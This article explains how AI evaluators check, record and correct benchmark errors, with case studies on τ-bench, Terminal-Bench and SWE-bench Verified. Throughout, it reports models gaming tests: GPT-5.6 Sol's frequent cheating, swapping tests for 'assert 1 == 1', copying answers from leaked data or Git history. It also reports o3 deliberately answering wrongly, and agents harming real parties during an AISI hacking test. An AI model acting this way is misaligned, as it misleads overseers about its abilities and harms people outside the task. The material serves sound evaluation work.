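# Quality assurance and error disclosure by organizations that evaluate AI

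## What AI evaluators do and how their results go wrong

An AI evaluator is an organization that tests AI systems and reports the results. Most tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems. Older benchmarks mostly posed questions and checked the answers. In an agentic benchmark, the model takes many steps using tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and is scored on the outcome, such as a program that runs or a flight booking in an airline's database.

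Developers do much of the testing themselves. At Anthropic, dedicated teams maintain the test infrastructure while product teams write most of the tasks, according to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. The non-profit METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) measures how much AI agents can do on their own, and has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Epoch AI, funded mainly by philanthropic grants, runs benchmarks and collects its own and others' results in a public database. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly assessed the hacking abilities of the model Kimi K3 in July 2026. Commercial testers include Irregular, a security company that has worked with AISI on how large a budget a hacking test needs and has had to deal with misconfigured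 tests of its own.

Developers use outside results partly to confirm that their internal tests measure what they should, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends. Governments also rely on outside results. AISI's mission, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, is to equip governments with an empirical understanding of how safe these systems are, and METR provides technical assistance to the European AI Office. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that users, investors and insurers also need some way to verify what developers say about their products.

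### One agentic test from start to finish

METR tests AI models on a suite of over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. To give an invented example, a model might have to repair a small accounting program that drops the last line of every file it exports. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the tests run. The result is a time horizon, which is the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time.

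Someone first writes the task: instructions, a starting state and a condition for success. A task is flawed if success depends on something the instructions leave out. Anthropic reports that an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, found this flaw. If the instructions ask for a script without saying where to save it, and the tests check only one folder, a model can do the work and still fail, which makes its score too low.

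The model then needs a test environment, meaning the machines, files and network in which it acts. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* shows how much the machines alone can affect scores. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same model and harness under six settings for computing resources. Under the strictest setting, which killed any process that even briefly exceeded its memory limit, infrastructure errors hit 5.8% of tasks. With no cap, they hit 0.5%, and the success rate was 6 percentage points higher. Not all of that gap is error. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra memory mostly prevented crashes on tasks the model would have failed anyway. Beyond that, it let the model try methods that had needed too much memory, which is arguably a different test. Tight limits therefore lower the score, but no single setting is the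 right baseline for measuring by how much.

A language model only produces text, and the software that turns it into an agent is called a harness, or scaffold. The harness includes the prompts, tools, limits and retries, and the loop that feeds results back to the model. Choosing a good harness is part of elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance. METR does this on a small, separate set of tasks before running the evaluation tasks, which guards against tuning the harness to the test. A poor choice lowers the score. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, Epoch AI found that switching harnesses changed the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

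METR then launches six independent runs of each task, roughly a thousand in all, each with a limit on time and on tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes). This would take about a day if nothing went wrong, but the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing, and METR has to restart runs. At this stage, an evaluator can mistake a technical fault for a wrong answer. When Epoch AI ran several open models through different hosting companies, some requests were rejected for exceeding a rate limit, and some replies were empty or broke off early. Epoch deliberately scored these errors as failures to see how much they mattered, and some hosts' scores dropped substantially. For its public database, Epoch normally resolves such errors before reporting results.

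Each run leaves a transcript, the full record of what the model wrote, did and received. If nobody reads it, a shortcut can count as a success and make the score too high. Our accounting program would get the same pass mark whether the model fixed the export or copied the expected output from a forgotten folder.

A grader decides whether the model completed the task. The grader may be a program, another model or a person, and it often works from an answer key, a set of reference answers or solutions. Graders can be too strict. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers, Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42%. An Anthropic researcher found that the grader rejected "96.12" because the key had "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some results involved chance, so nobody could reproduce them exactly. Anthropic reports a score of 95% after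 repairs, but it also switched to a less restrictive harness at the same time, so the repairs may not explain the whole rise. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, put the effect of the over-strict number matching at 17%, much less than the whole rise.

The evaluator turns hundreds of passes and fails into an estimate. METR fits a curve for the probability of success against the time each task takes a human, and reports the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, called the time horizon. Choices made at this stage can affect the result more than all the earlier steps. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated so often that the estimate depended on how METR treated the cheating. Counting those runs as failures gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. This may push the estimate down, since a model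 that cheated on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. Discarding the runs gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, but this pushes the estimate up because it credits the model with work it did not do. METR declined to treat any of the three as a robust measurement.

The published claim comes last, and it can go beyond what the test supports even when every earlier step was sound. In one set of AISI hacking tests, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the larger budget. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses this result to argue that such scores are only lower bounds. Writing "the model cannot do this" after the smaller test would understate the model's ability.

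### The kinds of error

The faults along this route fall mostly into six kinds. The examples are invented and all concern the accounting program.

| Kind of error | What happens | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Tasks or answers are in the model's training data, or within its reach during the test | The repaired program is on a public website that the model saw in training | Up |
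| Reward hacking | The model gets a high score by a shortcut the task's author did not intend | The model rewrites the tests so that they always pass | Up |
| Elicitation failure | The set-up keeps the model from showing what it can do | The harness stops the model after 20 steps, and the repair takes 30 | Down |
| Refusal | The model declines the task, and the grader counts a failure | The model takes the ledger for stolen data and will not open it | Down |
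| Deliberate underperformance (sandbagging) | The model does worse than it can, in order to affect what follows from the result | The model reasons that a high score will delay its release, and leaves the bug in | Down |
| Broken task | The task is unsolvable, ambiguous or wrongly graded | The tests look for a file name that the instructions never mention | Usually down |

The categories in the table can overlap. Kirgis and colleagues describe web-browsing agents that were supposed to research factual questions but found the benchmark's own dataset in a public repository and copied the answers. Under OpenAI's glossary, this would count as contamination, because the answers were available to the agents. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts searching the internet for solutions as cheating if it falls outside the task's scope or rules. The same incident can be both,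 and the label mainly affects the remedy. An evaluator can treat it as contamination and block the website, or treat it as cheating, forbid the search and check transcripts for it. Every model in AISI's analysis tried to cheat some of the time. Attempts don't by themselves inflate a score, and AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results. It believes its published results contain no undetected cheating, though no review can rule out cheating that it missed.

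The errors that lower a score are harder to tell apart, because refusals, deliberate wrong answers and real inability are all scored as failures. Kirgis and colleagues report that AISI researchers found they had underestimated models on a hacking test because some models refused outright and others quietly stopped engaging. The same paper cites work by the evaluator Apollo Research in which OpenAI's model o3 wrote that "we should intentionally answer incorrectly" to avoid being penalized for doing too well at physics. Evaluators could distinguish these cases from inability only by reading the transcripts. Broken tasks have a warning sign that takes less work to check. When a leading model fails a task in every one of many attempts, Anthropic suspects that the task is broken before it suspects that the model lacks the ability.

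One benchmark can contain several of these errors, some that raise the score and some that lower it. They may partly cancel out, so a plausible total score is weak evidence that the individual verdicts are right.

### Checking, recording and correcting

People often run together three duties under the name of quality assurance, and an evaluator can do well at one while neglecting the others.

Evaluators have a duty to check their results before publication, before anyone outside relies on them. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual reading to flag suspicious runs. Several human reviewers then examine the flagged runs and decide on any score changes. The whole evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) separates the question these transcript checks address, whether the evaluation worked as intended, from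 the question of what the model can do. AISI warns that faster release cycles could pressure evaluators to proceed before they have finished verifying.

Recording means keeping an account of what went wrong, such as crashed runs, repaired tasks and disqualified successes, whether or not it changed a published number. Testing laboratories log work that departed from their own procedures or requirements as "nonconforming work". A failure can be serious even if every published score is correct. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) concerns a hacking test in which some agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations on the live internet. AISI lists its own misconfigured instructions in some runs as a contributing factor, along with open internet access and the lack of live monitoring. It also gives the date, says that its security team noticed the problem, and lists the changes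 it is making. It revised no score, because the fault lay in how it ran the test. AISI also began checking past evaluations for similar behaviour, which is possible only if an evaluator has kept records.

A correction is a public, dated statement that a published result was wrong, with the revised result. METR keeps a dated list of updates on its time-horizon page, where on March 3, 2026 it acknowledged a mistake in the statistical method that had affected its measurements. Other people had by then copied the old figure into their own work, so quietly replacing it would have fixed only METR's page. Outsiders can help find such mistakes when a result is reproducible, meaning that another team that repeats the test with the same method gets the same answer. Epoch AI makes this easier for most of the benchmarks it runs itself by publishing logs of what the model wrote and how the grader scored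 it.

### Why an evaluator's error is different

Readers already discount what a developer says about its own model. Brundage and colleagues write that company statements may be based on better access but are less credible than statements from someone without a conflict of interest. Readers don't discount an evaluator's result in the same way, so a mistake in it has more influence.

Such a mistake could distort judgments about AI developers. Epoch AI tested whether developers exaggerate their results on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, by treating its own score for each model as the true value and checking whether the developer's figure differed from it by more than chance would allow. It found no such difference for the top models. This is reassuring, but it depends on Epoch's own scores being correct. A grading fault that lowered those scores by ten points could have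 cast suspicion on honest developers, and one that raised them could have hidden real exaggeration.

Evaluators also vary in how independent they are, and others who repeat their results tend to omit the limits on that independence. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* called METR's test of that model an "independent evaluation". But METR had worked under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI to review and approve its post about the test. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. It also says the public should not treat the exercise as robust formal oversight.

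One advantage developers have as evaluators is a strong motive to find errors that make their own models look bad. An Anthropic researcher, for example, found the faults in CORE-Bench that were lowering an Anthropic model's score. Developers presumably have less motive to look for errors that make their models look good, and those are the errors outsiders most need an evaluator to catch.

Five questions help in comparing failures. The first is whether the fault was in the task, the environment, the harness, the grader, the analysis or the claim. The second is which check would have caught it, and whether the evaluator could reasonably have run that check beforehand. The third is who found it, because a fault that only an outsider noticed suggests a gap in the evaluator's own checks. The fourth is how long it took to tell users, who go on relying on a wrong result until they hear about it.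 The fifth is whether the evaluator published a revised number with an explanation, a bare notice, or nothing.

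## τ-bench and the checklist for agentic benchmarks

τ-bench ("tau-bench") tests whether an AI agent can serve customers while following a company's rules. Sierra, which sells customer-service agents, released it in 2024 with 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks. In each task the agent gets a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database of reservations or orders. A second language model plays the customer, who might want to change a flight or exchange an item.

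When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the state that the correct actions would have produced. In some tasks it also searches the agent's replies for required text, such as a number. The agent passes if everything matches. Because an agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, τ-bench also reports pass^k, the probability that an agent passes the same task on all k attempts.

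### Passing by doing nothing

Some of the customers ask for things the agent should refuse. For example, a customer might ask to cancel a non-refundable ticket and get the money back. A competent agent looks up the reservation, checks it against the policy and declines without changing anything, so the database should end in the state it started in.

An agent that ends the conversation immediately, without reading the policy or looking anything up, also leaves the database unchanged. This task has no required text, so the program checks only the database, and the agent passes. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. They cite a score of 35% on the airline tasks for an agent built on GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's main models in 2024.

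Real agents compare even worse on pass^k. An agent that does nothing gets the same result every time, so its score stays at 38% however many attempts are required. That would have beaten every score for two or more attempts on an early leaderboard published with *τ-bench*, where the best airline agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 46% on one attempt, 33% on two and 23% on four.

Zhu and colleagues describe the flaw as overestimating performance by 38%, but that is the most it could add to a real model's score. A model that reads the policy and refuses for the right reason has earned its pass. The pass is an error only if the model gave up, or misunderstood the request and happened to change nothing.

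Zhu and colleagues use this case to explain two properties that an agentic benchmark needs. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the grader passes a run if and only if the agent completed the task. They present the do-nothing agent as a failure of task validity, because it succeeds without knowing anything about ticketing rules. It could equally be a failure of outcome validity, because the grader passed the run even though the customer never got an answer. The classification depends on whether "the task" means leaving the database in the correct state or dealing with the customer.

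An evaluator can expose this flaw by running a do-nothing agent on every task before releasing a benchmark. The agent takes only a few lines of code and needs no language model. If it scores much above zero, someone should look at each task it passed. Those tasks can stay in the benchmark, because knowing when to refuse is part of customer service. The grader could require the agent to look up the reservation first, or the evaluator could publish the do-nothing score beside the real ones as a floor.

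Two other checks take almost as little effort. Zhu and colleagues tried an agent that pastes the whole database into its reply. It passed 40% of the airline tasks, one more task than an agent that does nothing, because the extra task only required some text from the database. An evaluator can also find tasks that nobody can complete by running the reference solution to each task and checking whether it passes.

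### The checklist

Zhu and colleagues, who include staff of AISI, Amazon and several universities, published the Agentic Benchmark Checklist in July 2025. They collected the benchmarks that eight AI developers had used when announcing models between January 2024 and March 2025, added one that had won a conference award, and narrowed the resulting 78 to 17 agentic benchmarks. They based the checklist on the practices and known faults of those 17, on software-testing research and on their own experience of building benchmarks.

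The checklist has 43 items. Ten concern task validity, such as whether the agent is isolated from the answers, whether data left over from one task is cleared before the next, and whether anyone has investigated odd results, such as agents failing easy tasks. Another 20 concern outcome validity, and which of them apply depends on how the benchmark is graded. For example, one item for graders that search for text is whether an agent can pass by listing every possible answer, and one for graders that compare databases is whether the key includes every final state that a correct agent might reach. The remaining 13 concern reporting, including whether the authors publish their code, discuss known flaws, give statistical uncertainty and report the score of a trivial agent.

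Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten widely used benchmarks. They gave a benchmark one point for each item it satisfied and averaged over the items that applied. The table shows the percentages from their project page, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. The overall score is the unweighted average of the three parts.

| Benchmark | What agents do | Task validity | Outcome validity | Reporting | Overall |
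|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | Enter machine-learning competitions | 90 | 100 | 92 | 94 |
| Cybench | Solve hacking challenges | 100 | 100 | 69 | 90 |
| GAIA | Answer questions as a general assistant | 60 | 100 | 54 | 71 |
| τ-bench | Serve customers | 100 | 50 | 46 | 65 |
| OSWorld | Operate a desktop computer | 80 | 67 | 46 | 64 |
| SWE-Lancer | Do freelance software work | 80 | 50 | 54 | 61 |
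| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real software bugs | 100 | 50 | 31 | 60 |
| BIRD | Write database queries | 60 | 50 | 46 | 52 |
| WebArena | Use websites | 40 | 50 | 46 | 45 |
| KernelBench | Write fast code for graphics chips | 80 | 0 | 54 | 45 |

Daniel Kang, who co-wrote the checklist, summarized the audit in a blog post, *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*. Seven of the ten benchmarks contained shortcuts or impossible tasks, seven failed outcome validity, and eight did not disclose known issues. None of the ten had reported the score of a do-nothing agent. Only GAIA got the checklist's point for reporting the results of trivial agents, because it had reported how well a search engine did.

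Zhu and colleagues say that the flaws could make estimates of ability wrong by up to 100% in relative terms. The extreme case is SWE-Lancer, which stored its tests in a password-protected ZIP archive on the same file system that the agent worked in. The agent couldn't read the tests without the password, but it could list the files in the archive and replace them. It could therefore swap each test for one that always passes, such as "assert 1 == 1", and score 100% without doing any of the work. Zhu and colleagues demonstrated that this was possible, but not that any model on a leaderboard had done it. Their result is a reason to check transcripts, not to assume that published scores were fictitious. Running a do-nothing agent would not have revealed this flaw, because finding it takes a deliberate attempt to cheat.

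The fault in OSWorld lowered scores instead. Some of its tasks used live websites, and the grader checked the result by looking for particular elements in a page's code. On one site it looked for an element labelled "search-date", which the site's owners later removed, so the grader failed correct work. Changes like this had broken 13 of the 46 tasks that used the Chrome browser. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the broken tasks lowered the Chrome score of UI-TARS, then the best open-source agent on OSWorld, by 28 percentage points. But 13 is 28% of 46, so the estimate holds only if UI-TARS would have passed all 13.

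For KernelBench, they re-tested programs generated by a system from the company Sakana AI. The benchmark's grader ran each program on random numbers, but always in the same shape and memory layout, so code that would crash on other inputs could pass. For the re-test, they had a language model write additional tests, which they checked by hand. The paper reports that KernelBench had overstated the rate of correct programs by 31 percentage points. In a conference talk also titled *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken*, Kang said instead that 31% of the programs graded correct were wrong. The two statements agree only if every re-tested program had originally passed.

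Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a benchmark Zhu had led that tests whether agents can break into web applications. One attack makes a database pause if the attacker's guess about its contents is right, so the delay confirms the guess. The grader looked for the pause command in the database's log but did not check that the database had carried it out, so an agent could pass by putting the command anywhere in its request. This flaw had raised scores by 32.5 percentage points. In another attack, the agent has to trick the web application into contacting a forbidden server. Trial runs succeeded suspiciously often because agents could contact the server directly. Closing that route lowered success rates by 10%. These effects are large, but people who know both the checklist and the benchmark well are likely to get more out of the checklist than a newcomer would.

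### Corrections to τ-bench

Sierra had released a successor, τ²-bench, in June 2025, a month before the checklist came out. The new version had code fixes and a new set of telecom tasks, and a notice on the old version told users to switch. But the airline and retail tasks still had serious faults, as *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reported that December.

Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon read every airline and retail task and found that some of the answer keys were wrong. In one task, a customer complains about a delayed flight but doesn't want to change or cancel the booking. The policy allows a compensation certificate only after the customer has done one or the other, but the key required the agent to send a $150 certificate, so an agent that followed the policy failed. They estimate that errors like this capped scores at about 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail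 tasks. They also judged the instructions too vague in 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 retail tasks. In one example, the customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and only one counts as correct.

They released a corrected version called τ-bench Verified. On the airline tasks, GPT-5 rose from 45% to 79%, Claude Sonnet 4 from 51% to 72%, and the open model Qwen3-Thinking from 49% to 59%. GPT-5 moved from last of the three to first. With only 50 tasks and three runs each, chance could easily explain the original gaps between the models, but not GPT-5's 34-point rise. Some of that rise may come from the fuller instructions, which could make a task easier as well as fairer.

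None of the quick checks would have caught the wrong keys. The reference solution always passes because the key was made from it, so someone had to compare each key with the policy to find the errors. Correcting keys doesn't stop agents that do nothing from passing, and can let them pass more tasks. In the certificate task, the right outcome is now an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing would pass if the grader only compares databases.

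Sierra says it has since added many fixes from the community to the original tasks. It released them in March 2026 with τ³-bench, which includes more than 75 task fixes, and credited the analysis by Cuadron and colleagues. The fixes removed incorrect expected actions, clarified instructions and addressed impossible constraints. None of these changes would by itself make an agent that does nothing fail a task where the right answer is a refusal.

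The maintainers gave old scores less attention than old tasks. The leaderboard in the original repository stayed up below the notice about τ²-bench, including a score of 22.5% for GPT-4o mini, well below what an agent that does nothing scores. According to the wiki systems-analysis.ru, the repository is now explicitly labeled as outdated.

The clearest warnings came from researchers at Princeton University, who run a separate leaderboard for agents. Their page *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists 24 of the 50 tasks as having known faults, and *τ-bench (airline, clean)* covers only the other 26. The Princeton team also corrected an error of its own. According to a dated notice on *TAU-bench Airline*, it removed one agent's results on December 8, 2025, because a file of worked examples given to that agent contained tasks from the test. Princeton's site therefore offered more information about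 which τ-bench results to distrust than the original repository did.

### What the checklist scores leave out

The wrong keys also reveal a weakness in the audit. τ-bench got full marks for task validity, including the points for correct answers and solvable tasks, because, according to the score sheet, the τ-bench paper describes manual verification. That verification took place but missed the errors that Cuadron and colleagues found five months later. On items like these, the checklist gives credit for a documented effort to get the answers right, which an auditor can confirm more easily than the correctness of the answers.

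τ-bench's full marks for task validity are also odd because the paper uses τ-bench as its example of a benchmark that lacks task validity. The do-nothing flaw lost it points under outcome validity instead. As a result, τ-bench is not among the seven benchmarks with "shortcuts or impossible tasks", a count that matches the number scoring below 100 for task validity. MLE-bench is among them, although the only task validity point it lost was for not giving the versions of tools such as Python in its instructions. That omission is worth fixing, but it is neither a shortcut nor an impossible task.

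Auditors can also contradict themselves, as Zhu and colleagues do on whether WebArena meets the item requiring evidence that its language-model grader is accurate. One WebArena question asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to the airport. The correct answer is 63 minutes, but the grader accepted an agent's reply that the walk takes 45 minutes and the drive 8. In the main text, Zhu and colleagues say that WebArena fails the item. In their score sheet, they give it the point because its developers had measured the grader's accuracy. Both verdicts are defensible, depending on whether the item requires developers only to measure the grader's accuracy or also to show that it is high.

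The total scores are harder to defend, because they give a fatal flaw the same weight as a minor omission and count reporting as a third of the grade. SWE-Lancer, where an agent could get 100% without solving anything, scored slightly higher overall than SWE-bench Verified, where Zhu and colleagues put the overestimate at around 2%. I trust the individual findings, most of which came with an experiment, far more than the ranking.

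### Terminal-Bench: careful review and what it missed

Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, shows how much thorough review before release can achieve. In *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor*, Merrill and Shaw (2025) presented version 2.0 as a better-verified replacement for the first version, in which users had found faulty tasks. One of those tasks involved downloading a YouTube video, and a solution could work one day and fail the next because YouTube kept changing its defences against bots.

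The 89 tasks in version 2.0 got an average of three hours of human review each, and the team had an AI agent try to cheat on every one. In *Every Benchmark is Broken*, a blogger writing as jonathanpgabor then asked Claude Opus 4.5 to rate how well each task's tests covered its instructions. Claude rated 15 tasks low. The blogger, a research fellow at a company that sells auditing tools, checked them by hand and judged two to be false alarms and three to be beyond his expertise, which leaves ten with real problems. In the worst-rated task, the agent must recover lost changes to a website from its version history and merge them. The finished files were also in a folder the agent could see, and the tests only compared file contents, so the agent could pass by copying them.

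The post called for a version 2.1 that simply fixed the faults, and the Terminal-Bench team released one on May 6, 2026, with repairs to 28 of the 89 tasks. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit behind it. In 57% of the repaired tasks, the instructions and the tests disagreed. One task's tests required a database file to stay identical byte for byte, which the instructions never mentioned. In 43%, something outside the benchmark, such as a software package or a website, had changed since its release, so no review before release could have caught the problem. In 29%, the limits on memory, time or other resources were too tight. Some tasks had more than one fault.

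Buchanan and colleagues re-ran 19 agents on both versions. Scores changed by up to 12 percentage points and rankings by up to three places, but the overall order stayed nearly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.958 (1 would mean an identical order). Five tasks accounted for about 63% of the total change in pass rates on the repaired tasks. Agents had often solved these five correctly, but the tests had rejected their solutions. The two weakest agents scored slightly lower on the new version, partly because repairing a hard task does little to raise the score of an agent that can't solve it anyway. The changes mattered more for choosing between agents with similar scores than for following the general trend.

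Outsiders had already found many of these faults. The Chinese developer Z.ai had flagged 11 of the 28 faulty tasks in its own corrected version, and five more came from public reports. The new audit added 14, with some overlap. In that audit, AI agents gathered evidence, classified each task's fault using a rubric based on the checklist, and ran the reference solution, while human maintainers decided on the repairs. Measured against the final list, the agents had a precision of 57.1% and a recall of 71.4%, which implies that they flagged 35 tasks, 20 of which needed repair, and missed eight faulty ones. These figures may overstate the agents' accuracy, since their findings had helped to produce the final list.

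Human judgement varied too. The release note for version 2.1 attributes nine faults to outside changes, while the later paper, with the same lead author, counts 12. When Buchanan and colleagues tried their method on 34 tasks from other benchmarks, it flagged 14, and human reviewers confirmed 12 of those. The method missed a wrong reference answer and a question with two plausible answers, the kind of faults that take subject knowledge to spot.

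In a comment on the blog post, a professional benchmark maintainer objected to frequent repairs on the grounds that a benchmark is useful because it stays the same, and that developers often withdraw old models before anyone can re-test them. Terminal-Bench 4.0, which fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, addresses this with its version number. A change in the first digit means the tasks or resources have changed, so agents must run the test again. A change in the second means only the grading has changed, so old runs must be regraded. A change in the third leaves old scores usable as they are. An evaluator that has kept its old runs can therefore correct a withdrawn model's score after a grading error, but not after a change to the task itself.

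## SWE-bench Verified: a corrected benchmark found faulty again

SWE-bench, which researchers at Princeton released in 2023, tests whether AI agents can fix real software problems. Its 2,294 tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs. The agent gets a bug report and the project's code from before the bug was fixed, and has to write a patch (a set of changes to the code).

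SWE-bench uses unit tests, short programs that each check one behaviour of the code, to determine whether the patch works. It reuses tests that the programmers who fixed the bug wrote or changed at the time. Some of these tests fail before the fix and pass after it, so they should show whether the bug is gone. Others pass both before and after, and catch patches that break something else. The patch has to pass both sets, and the agent sees neither. Reusing tests makes it easy to create realistic tasks, but the programmers wrote the tests to confirm their own fix, not to judge every fix someone else might write.

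### Tests that reject correct fixes

OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench in its Preparedness Framework, the policy under which it tracks dangerous abilities in its models. A benchmark that scored models too low could hide a risk, and some of the failures looked like the benchmark's fault. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had reported that a function ignored its "copy" setting. The project decided to retire the setting, and its test, shortened here, requires a warning to that effect:

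```python
msg = "'copy' param is unused and has been deprecated ..."
with pytest.warns(DeprecationWarning, match=msg):
    vectorizer.transform(data, copy=True)
```

This test is too narrow because an agent that deals with the complaint by making the setting work still fails. An agent that guesses it should add a warning also fails unless it happens to use the same wording as the programmers, who agreed on it in a discussion the agent can't see.

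OpenAI and the benchmark's creators had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on the severity of two faults, a vague description and tests that would reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed every task that any developer rated 2 or 3 for either fault, along with tasks that had another major fault.

The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI rejected 68.3% in all, leaving about 540, and released 500 of those as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. The new set had fewer hard tasks, which explains some of the rise, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the screening removed impossible tasks.

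The screening was strict, but it mostly covered errors that lower scores. It had no rating for tests that accept wrong solutions, so developers could only mention them in a free-text field.

### Tests that accept wrong fixes

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, looked for tests that were too weak. One of their examples comes from seaborn, a library for drawing charts, where a curve-fitting function could not cope with missing data. An agent from IBM removed the blanks from the x and y columns separately, then raised an error if the columns no longer had the same length. In simplified form:

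```python
# The agent's fix
x = data["x"].dropna()
y = data["y"].dropna()
if len(x) != len(y):
    raise ValueError("lengths differ")

# The project's test: both columns have blanks
data.loc[5:9, ["x", "y"]] = None
fit(data)      # lengths match, so the fix passes

# The added test: only x has blanks
data.loc[5:9, "x"] = None
fit(data)      # lengths differ, so the fix fails
```

Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o write extra tests, for about $1.60 per task, and ran them on the original human fix and on agents' patches from the public leaderboard. When a patch behaved differently from the human fix, two of the researchers read the code to decide whether the old tests were inadequate. The team found weak tests in 26 of the 500 Verified tasks. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for those 26 tasks, and 92 of those patches were wrong.

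They also found a fault in the grading software, which reads a log to determine which tests passed. When a log entry ran over two lines, the software could mistake a comment for a test name. Correcting this changed the list of expected tests in 271 of the 500 tasks and exposed 79 wrong patches. Some patches failed on both counts, so the total, counting each patch once, was 169.

The corrections changed the rank of 11 of the 45 agents on the leaderboard, or 24%, because the scores were so close together. The changes in score were small. The 169 wrong patches come to fewer than four per agent on average, or less than one percentage point of the score. Amazon's agent lost seven patches and fell from 55% to 53.6%, level with its closest rival, devlo, which lost three.

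UTBoost probably found only part of the problem, because it could examine only tasks that at least one agent had solved, and the quality of its tests was limited by GPT-4o's ability to write them. A later project, SWE-ABS, generated plausible but wrong patches and wrote tests to reject them. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) reports that these tests rejected about 20% of the accepted patches from the top 30 submissions, and that all 30 changed rank. Some of the new tests may be too narrow, but that alone is unlikely to explain so many rejections.

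A project may not want a patch even if it passes good tests. METR (2026) had maintainers of the projects review patches that had passed, and they would have rejected about half. Maintainers can also reject working code for being badly written, so this isn't an error rate for the tests. METR also checked 27 issues for valid patches that the tests had rejected, and found this in only one.

### The answers in the version history

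Programmers track changes to a project with Git, a program that keeps every past version. In SWE-bench, the history in the agent's copy of the project should have ended just before the fix, but some later history remained. An agent could display it by typing "git log --all". One agent working on pytest, a testing tool, noted that later versions had already fixed the bug and said it would apply the same fix.

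A GitHub user called jacobkahn reported this on SWE-bench's bug-report page in 2025 (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*). The maintainers confirmed it there and answered questions on a public forum. They had written code to remove the later history and believed it worked. They began distributing new test environments without the later commits (saved changes) and said they would make transcripts easier to browse so more people could look for cheating.

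They also said that the leak had affected a tiny fraction of agents in a tiny fraction of their runs, and that the overall trends were unchanged. They may well be right, because the team had read many transcripts and had seen the behaviour only in recent models. But they needed stronger evidence to reassure readers about published scores. According to the comment they pointed to, the search was quick and preliminary, and there was no method for checking old transcripts automatically.

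The announcement also reached few people who didn't follow the bug reports. In May 2026 the news list on SWE-bench's website included new tools and benchmarks going back to 2024, but not the leak. Anyone could have found the fault before release by running one Git command in each test environment. After release, an evaluator can search its old transcripts for the command, much as CAISI has searched its own logs. Epoch AI says on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that its version of the test deletes all history after the bug report and blocks network access.

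### OpenAI stops reporting the benchmark

On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which it had helped to create, and advised other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's findings.

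OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers judged 59.4% of the tasks to have faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible. *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, Latent Space's interview with two OpenAI researchers, gives the counts for the main faults. In 49 tasks the tests were too narrow, and in 26 they checked for features the description never mentioned. Seven more tasks had other problems.

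One of the narrow tests is for a task from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. The task is to make pylint's diagrams show the declared types of variables. The test begins by importing a function called "get_annotation", which the original programmer created, so an agent that solves the problem without a function of that name fails before the test checks anything. In another task, from the mathematics library SymPy, the tests cover three bugs that the original programmer fixed together, but the description covers only one of them.

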